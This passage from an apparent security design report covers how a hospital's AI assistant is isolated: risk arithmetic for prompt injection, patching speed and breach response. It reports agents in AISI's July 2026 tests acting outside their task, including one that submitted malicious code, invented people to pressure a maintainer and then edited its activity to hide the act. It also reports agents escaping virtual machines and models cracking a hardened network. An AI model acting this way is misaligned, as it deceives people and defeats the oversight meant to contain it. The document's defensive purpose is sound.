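| One administrator account controls both, and an attacker steals it | 2% | 3.5% |
| Both instances run the same model, and one injected text fools both | 3% | 4.2% |
| All three causes are present, each independent of the others | 5.9% | 6.5% |

With all three causes, the risk is more than three times what multiplication suggests, although neither safeguard has become weaker on its own.

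The formula also helps a designer decide what to fix first. With only the shared administrator account, strengthening the boundary until q is 5% lowers the risk from 3.5% to 2.6%. Giving the two components separate accounts lowers it to 2.0%, even if each new account is as likely to be stolen as the shared one. The 2.0% figure assumes that the thefts are independent, so one person should not keep both passwords on the same laptop.

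The hospital's readers and actors have separate guest kernels, but both still depend on the same KVM if their virtual machines run on one server. A second server removes that dependence. Using different models may slightly reduce the chance that one injected text fools both, although models from one developer could share weaknesses. Restricting the reader's output to a type and a date reduces that chance more, because injected text that would fool the actor never reaches it.

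Real values for p and q are hard to obtain. If n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, because a higher rate would produce a success at least 95% of the time. A reviewer who sends 300 hostile documents without a success can claim a rate below about 1%, but only for attacks like those in the test. An attacker can also keep sending emails for a year, so for prompt injection alone it is safer to set p to 1. The risk is then the chance that the boundary fails against someone who already controls the reader, which the test with the replacement program examines.

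### Risks that isolation does not remove

A component can misuse rights that it is supposed to have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that did this in July 2026 while AISI was testing their hacking ability. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. None of the agents tried to break out. But in 10 of 122 runs, agents used the internet to take 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

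In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent left public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used, so separate virtual machines did not isolate the runs from each other.

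The hospital's actor has far fewer rights, but it could still misuse the one reply it is allowed to send, and a stronger virtual machine would not prevent that. False content in a valid form, such as a wrong date from a compromised reader, also passes every boundary.

Isolation also depends on the programs that enforce it. For example, if the credential proxy accepted a token from a previous case, the limit of one record would no longer hold. The reviewer should test the proxy with malformed, repeated and out-of-order requests, and a second engineer should read all of its source code.

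### AI-driven attacks and the time available for patching

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) points to tests in August 2026 in which a cyber-capable agent repeatedly escaped ordinary virtual machines.

In December, AISI published results for entire simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches for attacks on each machine. AISI did not plant a weakness, and a model starts on an ordinary attacker's computer without a login and has to gain control of the research domain.

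Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold much longer.

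The test was easier than an attack on a well-run company in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and the machines lacked patches from September onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. A test from the attacker's starting computer could have revealed that mistake, and the second acceptance step in the hospital should reveal mistakes of the same kind.

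Even with these reservations, the results are a reason to patch known flaws sooner. A server patched weekly may have a published flaw for 168 hours, enough for almost eleven median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra one after another. Each run costs about as much as the hospital spends on models and machines in a month. The models also had to find a way in themselves, while an attacker can learn where to look by studying the published fix.

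The safeguards on commercial models may not protect defenders for long. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may, in 2027, reach abilities comparable to those shown in the December test.

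Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it advises organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Few organisations work that fast. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the British government recently cut its average time from 50 days to eight, which is still longer than twelve median runs.

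Weekly updates are therefore still fast enough for the hospital's routine fixes, but too slow for a serious flaw in the host's kernel, Firecracker, gVisor or a proxy. The code runner's server is the easiest to patch quickly because it stores nothing between attachments. It can install urgent updates automatically and restart, while the credential proxy sends attachments to staff for the few minutes this takes. If no patch exists yet, the hospital should send all attachments to staff until one does.

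Patching closes the easier routes of attack, but it will not stop an attacker who finds an unknown flaw. Operators have to limit the damage from such attacks through monitoring and by restricting what a compromised component can affect.

### The case that well-configured boundaries hold

Some engineers take a more reassuring view of the incidents of 2026, arguing that established, minimal boundaries have mostly held and that attackers usually got through custom software or a configuration mistake. Anthropic reported this pattern for its own products, where the part that failed was a proxy it had written. TechRadar's article similarly claims that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of OpenAI's July incident. Irregular traced its customers' incidents to one fault in one test scenario.

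The security company CrowdStrike has tested many agents built to attack, and its *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that none has escaped from the company's sandboxes, which use seven independent layers of control. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the result depends on how capable the agents were and how long they tried.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The same model completed Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened. Both results can be right, because evaluators use "hardened" for different levels of protection and AISI's network had the router mistake. The word is therefore a poor basis for a purchasing decision.

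The argument is convincing as advice on where to spend effort. The August tests covered ordinary virtual machines, whereas the hospital's code runner has few devices and no network card. But PwnEscape was a flaw in Linux's own code for virtual machines, so careful configuration alone is not enough. A reviewer with ten days could reasonably spend seven on the proxies and the configuration, and the other three on patching and on what happens if the virtual machine fails.

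### Responding to a breach

AISI's July incident shows how much the delay before an alarm matters. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice unusual traffic until 28 July. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

If the hospital reacted at the same speed, an attacker who controlled the reader and the actor could see up to 73 hours of cases. At the limit of 60 an hour, that is 4,380 records, only 60 of them seen in the hour after the alarm. The assistant normally handles about eight messages an hour, so the credential proxy could stop automatically at 25 an hour. An attacker would then have to stay below that rate and could see fewer than 1,800 records in the same time. Someone could also trigger the stop on purpose by sending many emails, but that would only make more work for the staff.

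TechRadar's article argues that the first response should be automatic, that an operator on site should respond second, and that a regulator should mainly check both. This suits the hospital, where there may be no engineer awake at three in the morning. Software should be able to stop the assistant, but only a person should be able to restart it.

After an alarm, the hospital should:

1. Stop opening cases and send all incoming mail to staff.
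2. Disconnect the affected servers from the network, but leave them running.
3. Revoke the mailbox token, the database password, the model keys and every case token. The mailbox token comes first if an attacker could use it from elsewhere.
4. Copy the affected machines' memory and disks for investigators, and store the copies offline because they may contain patient data.
5. Rebuild the components on patched servers, from images made before the attack and with new credentials.
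6. Use the log to list every affected case, check the replies and telephone patients who may have received wrong advice.

In a rehearsal, staff go through the same steps with invented patients, and somebody times each step. Staff should try the old credentials after revoking them, since a forgotten copy of a service may still accept them. They should also rebuild from the stored images without help from the engineer who made the images.

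Rebuilding can take much longer than containment. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were still offline a week after an AI-enabled attack. In a week without the assistant, the hospital's staff would have to answer about 1,400 messages by hand, so the rehearsal should include a day of answering messages this way.

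The hospital should restart the assistant only after removing the cause. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning its evaluations. If the hospital cannot find the cause, it can restart the assistant without attachments and have staff approve every reply.
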